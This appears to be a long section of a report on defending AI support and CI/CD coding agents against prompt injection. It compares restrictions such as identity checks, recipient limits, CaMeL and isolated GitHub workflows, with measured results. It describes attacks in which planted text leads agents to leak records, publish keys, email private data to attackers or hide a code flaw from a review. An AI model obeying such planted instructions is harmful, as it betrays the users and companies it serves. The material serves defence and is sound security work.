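Anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories, so a researcher can check thousands of them without contacting the projects, and an attacker can choose targets the same way. Wang and colleagues analysed their whole collection in about 12 minutes.

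A support agent's permissions are mostly hidden, so outsiders have to probe each agent separately. The agent's answers may be wrong, and a responsible researcher will stop before proving the most serious flaws on a live system.

This difference biases the published numbers:

published count = agents deployed × share exposed × share that outsiders can check

As a hypothetical example, suppose companies run 1,000 coding agents with CI/CD access and 1,000 customer-service agents with email access, and 10% of each are exposed. If outsiders can check 80% of the coding agents but only 5% of the customer-service agents, they will find about 80 exposed coding agents and five exposed customer-service agents. The counts would differ sixteenfold even though the exposure rates are equal.

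The bias shows in what researchers can establish about each case, but not in every headline figure, since Zenity's total of more than 3,000 is larger than any of the confirmed pipeline counts. For pipelines, researchers can name the workflow and the path an attacker would take, but there is no comparable public list of support agents and their permissions. The lack of such a list is almost no evidence about whether support agents are safer.

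Private repositories are also hidden from scans, so the GitHub studies mostly cover open-source projects. A company's internal coding agent may have far more valuable credentials than any agent counted in these studies. But strangers usually can't file issues in a private repository, so they lose the easiest way to reach the agent.

Surveys of the people who run agents can cover hidden ones. Claw Times reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals for a study published in April 2026. In 53% of their organisations, an AI agent had exceeded its intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity commissioned the study.

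Those percentages don't measure exposure to outside attackers. An agent can exceed its permissions by mistake, and an organisation may not know what an agent could do if someone hijacked it. The figures also combine all kinds of agent. The companies that host support agents could produce a much better count, because they hold their customers' settings. Microsoft, for example, could report how many Copilot Studio agents start running when anyone emails them, read customer records and can send mail to any address.

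## Evidence on which restrictions stop which attacks

A company can remove some of the access an attack needs, but each restriction also limits the work the agent can do. Researchers have measured this trade-off on real GitHub workflows. The evidence for customer-service agents is weaker, mostly vendors' documentation, simulated office work, and designs that researchers have analyzed but not tested. Researchers have rerun few of the earlier attacks against systems with these restrictions, so judgements about whether a restriction would have stopped an attack are usually based on how the attack worked.

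### Checking the customer's identity outside the model

When a customer-service agent on Salesforce's platform fetches an order, the software does so under the agent's identity, not the customer's. This puts the agent in the position of Hardy's compiler. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* therefore requires the lookup itself to establish whose data it may touch, and gives this example:

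1. The agent emails a one-time password to the customer. Once the customer repeats it, the software stores the customer's ID in a variable that the customer cannot fill in.
2. The customer supplies an order number.
3. The lookup reads the stored ID and returns an error if it is empty or matches nobody.
4. The lookup fetches that customer's orders and searches only those for the order number.

In the last step, a lookup of somebody else's order number returns nothing, even if an attacker has manipulated the model into requesting it. This restriction would have stopped Tenable's request for other people's reservations and Zenity's theft of Salesforce records. The same check on account changes would have stopped the polite impostor and the Instagram takeovers. Meta did check the email address, but the check was faulty, so the software that verifies customers needs as much testing as the model.

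For less sensitive actions, Salesforce accepts an email address plus one private fact about the customer. This is weaker than a one-time password because a private fact can leak and still work afterwards. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* offers ready-made identification steps, but each company is responsible for using them.

Identity checks would not have stopped ForcedLeak or PipeLeak, because in both attacks an employee authorized to read the sales leads started the agent. The checks also exclude some honest people. A customer who has lost access to their old mailbox can't receive the password, and a son writing about his mother's order will need her help. The checks also prevent the agent from searching other customers' complaints for the same fault, which a human clerk might do.

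### Limiting where mail can go

A fixed list of recipients would have protected Zenity's replica, closed PipeLeak's email route, and prevented De Ceukelaire from sending phishing mail through a company's chatbot. It would not have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow, where the stolen text went into a ticket the attacker could read.

This restriction also stops the agent from writing to a courier or supplier on a customer's behalf. A person could approve those messages, as Meta proposes for Email-Bot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting internal email from that review, because a hijacked agent can also deceive employees.

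### Narrowing what a customer's message can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through three designs for a furniture shop's chatbot, judging the usefulness and security of each by argument, without running tests.

The first restriction uses a classifier to reject messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier makes one decision per message, so an attacker can put a hostile request in the same message as a question about sofas.

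In the second design, the action selector, the model only matches the message to an entry on a fixed list, and the result goes to the customer without returning to the model. Hostile text in a customer record therefore never reaches the model. In one example, the chatbot sends customers who want a new password to the website's settings page, where they have to log in. This would stop the polite impostor too, but only because the list doesn't include changing the account directly. The chatbot has to turn away any reasonable request that its developers didn't foresee.

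The third design deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query. A second step then writes the answer from the query and its result. If an honest customer pastes in text written by an attacker, that text can no longer make the answer leak data through a link. However, the answer also can't address anything in the message that the query left out.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

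CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows more varied work. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the parts. Suppose a shop's standing request is "answer the sender's question about their order":

1. A planning model reads only that request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order, drafts an answer and sends it.
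2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer as a value, with tags that record where it came from and how the program may use it. The planning model never reads the answer.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the shop's policy.

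If the email causes the quarantined model to return another customer's order number, the program will look up the wrong order. But the record carries the other customer's tag, and a suitable policy stops the interpreter from sending it. The tags are a version of Hardy's capabilities, because they attach the permission to the data.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with the checks switched off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent's success at its legitimate tasks collapsed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a comparatively modest loss of task success in tests on AgentDojo, where CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request. The difference may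 come from the models, since CaMeL needs one that can write a good program without seeing the data. CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters in a comparison in *ToolFence* (2026), though speed matters less for email than for live chat.

CaMeL's original evaluation counted two injections as successful. One was a false alarm, in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the test software scored the quotation as an attack. In the other, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had written. Other systems that track data in a similar way leave much the same cases unsolved, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. A support agent often faces the second problem, because its job is to do what a stranger's email asks.

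The same rerun shows that a careless standing request can defeat the design's protections. When told to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool. Without policy checks, whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. A shop that told its agent to "do whatever the customer asks" would risk the same result.

Splitting the work among several agents can also reintroduce the vulnerability. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attack in which two agents correctly treat hostile text from a database as data, then pass it to an email agent. The email agent's planning model reads the text as part of its instructions and sends private information to the attacker. Pylon rejected a handover between its agents for the same reason.

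Newer systems try to reduce the drawbacks of these restrictions. RANDORI, proposed in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reportedly achieves near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent, but that result comes from its own designers and needs independent testing. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

A fixed plan suits coding less well, because a programmer often has to see one result before choosing the next command. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it safest to have a quarantined model reduce outside code to a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An injection would be unlikely to survive in such a list. But the agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on when using other people's code, and it couldn't review a stranger's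 pull request from the list alone.

### Eight configurations of a real pipeline

The best measurements come from Isbarov and colleagues, who tested restrictions in temporary GitHub repositories. They ran nine attacks through pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks, and repeated each five times.

| Restriction | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
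| Keep the repository token out of the downloaded files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown restrictions together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
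| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The token restriction takes one line in the workflow. It stops GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository from saving the token among the files, where an agent can read it. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the step, with or without an agent.

Limiting who can start a run looks perfect partly because all nine attacks came from outsiders. It would have stopped a stranger from starting Cline's agent or Google's issue-sorting agent. It would not have stopped GitLost or the attack on GitHub's Copilot, because in both, someone on the project assigned the issue to the agent. RyotaK found that the check can also be faulty. GitHub Agentic Workflows block pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. An agent meant to sort strangers' issues could do almost none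 of its job under a limit on authors.

Removing the shell would have blocked the suspected attack route at Cline, where the attacker needed to run code to alter the cache. However, an agent without a shell can't run tests or reproduce a crash. Removing the shell would not have stopped Meged's later theft of secrets from Claude Code, which used commands that only read files.

Four of the nine attacks didn't misuse any tool. In one, the pull request contained a flawed security check and a file with instructions for the reviewing agent not to comment on that type of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the flaw when the file was absent but not when it was present. Limiting the agent's tools can't prevent this, because the harm is that the review omits the flaw. Stopping the agent from merging the change doesn't fix the review either, but a person can still catch the flaw.

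Another of the nine attacks only wastes money. A very long pull request cost the project $1.11 in model charges, or $0.32 if the model refused. Limiting input size reduces the cost but also blocks some large, legitimate changes.

The tests are small, so an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, by the researchers' calculation. The restrictions in the table apply to pull requests, so the results carry over only loosely to an agent that reads issues.

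### Separating the reader from the writer

GitHub Agentic Workflows put the agent that reads outside text and the software that acts on its conclusions in separate jobs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describe a run in roughly this order:

1. Software cleans the incoming text, for example by removing control characters and links to untrusted sites.
2. The agent works in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall lets it reach only listed websites. A separate program holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model.
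3. The agent saves any comment, label or code change it wants to make as a proposal.
4. A second AI agent, which can't write to the repository either, inspects the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the run.
5. Another job, which does have write permission, carries out the proposals that fit the project's limits, such as no more than three pull requests per run.

Google's issue-sorting agent could not have published its model key under this design, because it would never have held it. GitHub warns that hostile code in the agent's container may still be able to use the forwarding program. An attacker could therefore run up the project's bill, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

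A read-only token also blocks the attack RyotaK described, in which a stolen token with permission to label issues could also edit a maintainer's request. The writing job still needs a token with write access, but it doesn't run the agent.

Because the writing happens after the agent has stopped, it can't open a pull request, watch the tests fail and correct its work in the same run. GitHub describes the drawback as one extra job. Isolation also involves a tradeoff, because coding agents need compilers and other programs on the runner. GitHub compromises between usefulness and security by letting the agent see much of the runner's file system but hiding selected parts of it.

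GitLost needed neither a secret nor a direct write to succeed against an Agentic Workflow, because the workflow's settings allowed the agent to read private data and post public comments. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* concludes that the workflow's security layers can't make an overly broad credential harmless. GitHub's documentation also says that a permissive configuration can defeat the design. A scan for leaked passwords may not flag a comment that contains ordinary source code.

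Separating the jobs protects the repository from unauthorised changes better than it protects private text. A token with narrower access would have prevented the GitLost attack. Four months before the attack became public, GitHub had announced plans for rules that depend on whether a repository is public or private. Such a rule could keep private text out of public comments while letting the agent use it elsewhere.

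### What Cline changed

Cline removed its issue-sorting agent entirely, so maintainers have to sort issues themselves for now. Rizwan says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell access.

Cline also removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. The issue agent can therefore no longer affect the release through a shared cache, and neither can any other agent or ordinary script that later lets a stranger run code. The change would also have blocked the poisoned-cache step in Worty and Madder's attack on Codex. The release workflow is slower because it now downloads its packages again each time, but it can still do everything it did before.

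Cline replaced its long-lived npm publishing tokens with OIDC, a system in which a workflow proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. With OIDC, a credential copied in early February would have expired by 17 February, when somebody published the unauthorised package. Staff also could not have revoked the wrong token, because there would have been no permanent token to revoke. The drawback is that nobody can publish from their own computer with a saved token.

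Short-lived credentials alone don't stop an attacker who controls the release workflow while it is running, because the attacker could publish immediately. Each new version of Cline carries a signed record of the workflow and source code behind it, but a version built from a poisoned cache could also carry a genuine record. Removing the cache prevents that, though a malicious package from an outside supplier could still get in.

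### What a person can check

Salesforce has gradually required human confirmation for more agent actions. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced this requirement for built-in actions including resetting a password, cancelling an order and opening a support case. After PipeLeak, Salesforce also made approval the default for email actions. That default may not cover everything, because Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* says custom actions can still send email without confirmation unless a company turns confirmation on for each action.

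Whether confirmation stops an attack depends on who is asked to confirm. Salesforce's guide for developers has the agent ask its user. In PipeLeak the user was an employee, who might well have questioned why reviewing a sales lead required emailing a stranger. In a customer-service chat the user is the customer, and an impostor who requests a password reset will also confirm it. Asking the customer to confirm therefore protects honest customers from planted instructions but doesn't protect the company from dishonest customers.

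The number of requests also affects how carefully people read them. Suppose a shop sends 400 replies a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one. The checking takes three hours and 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless messages. If software approves replies to verified customers and passes on only the unusual 5%, the employee can check the remaining 20 in ten minutes.

There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rely on research into mental fatigue and privacy notifications in apps, which suggests that people stop reading requests that annoy them. They add that experts often ignore useful advice from software, while laypeople tend to trust it too much.

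A reviewer can usually judge an email reply more easily than a code change, because the reply is short and the recipient and whole message are visible. Stolen data can still hide in characters that the screen doesn't display, but software can remove those before sending. An account change is even shorter than a reply but harder to judge, because a request to replace an address looks the same whether it comes from a customer or an impostor. The reviewer needs to see whether the person has passed an identity check.

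Code changes can be hard to review because they may run to hundreds of lines and their effects depend on other files and packages. If a hijacked agent wrote the summary, as in NVIDIA's test, a reviewer who reads only the summary approves the change based on the attacker's description. Code review also doesn't protect against a poisoned cache like Cline's.

Maintainers can also approve a run before the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing a run blocks every attack they tested, but approving it leaves the agent as exposed as it would be without the check. This check works only if the maintainer can recognise a hostile contribution, and GitHub doesn't display some of the text that the agent will read.

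### The case for filters and better models

Filters and better-trained models can help where no access restriction does, which is the best argument for them. A reviewing agent has to read the code it reviews, so only a model that resists manipulation, or a careful person, can stop a hostile file from biasing its opinion. The same applies to a wrong label or a false statement in a reply to a customer.

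Some evidence suggests that newer models resist hostile instruction files better. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, older Claude and GPT models followed these files every time, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model tested, still followed them. With only two such attacks per model, the tests are too small to establish a trend.

Filters also interfere little with useful work, apart from false alarms and some delay. The reduction in success rates that Anthropic measured will hinder an attacker who can risk only a few public attempts. But adaptive attackers and polite impostors can still get past these measures, so a company should add them to an agent whose access is already limited, and shouldn't treat them as a reason to restore that access.

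### The two example agents redesigned

The redesigned support agent answers strangers only from public documents. Once a customer has passed an identity check, the agent can read that customer's orders and earlier messages, but it can reply only to the address on file. Its replies contain no remote images and link only to the company's own site. The agent can pass on a request to change the email address on file, but the account system makes the change only after the customer confirms it from the old address. Staff handle requests from customers who can no longer use the old address.

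The redesigned pipeline agent reads one issue at a time from a public repository. It has no access to a shell, secrets or the cache, and it can only choose one label from a fixed list. A second job, which doesn't use a model, checks that the label is on the list and applies it. The release workflow uses no cache and receives its publishing credential for a single run.

| | Support agent before | Support agent after | Pipeline agent before | Pipeline agent after |
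|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to leak private data to an outsider | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ways to change something | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The support agent can still read two private stores and send through one channel. That leaves two paths, but both return a customer's data to the same customer. The pipeline agent has one remaining path, the label. These counts of remaining paths assume that the surrounding software works, and in Meta's case it did not.

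Some abuse remains possible. An attacker can forge a customer's address and cause the support agent to send that customer a confusing reply. A malicious issue can get the wrong label, which might hide a serious bug report or, if that label triggers another workflow, cause more serious harm. Both agents still cost money every time a stranger makes them run.

The support agent can still do most of its routine work and loses mainly the cases where a customer can't prove who they are. The pipeline agent loses much more, because it can no longer run code, investigate a fault or explain its conclusion. A project that needs those abilities could run a second, more capable agent only on issues that a maintainer has read and rewritten in their own words.
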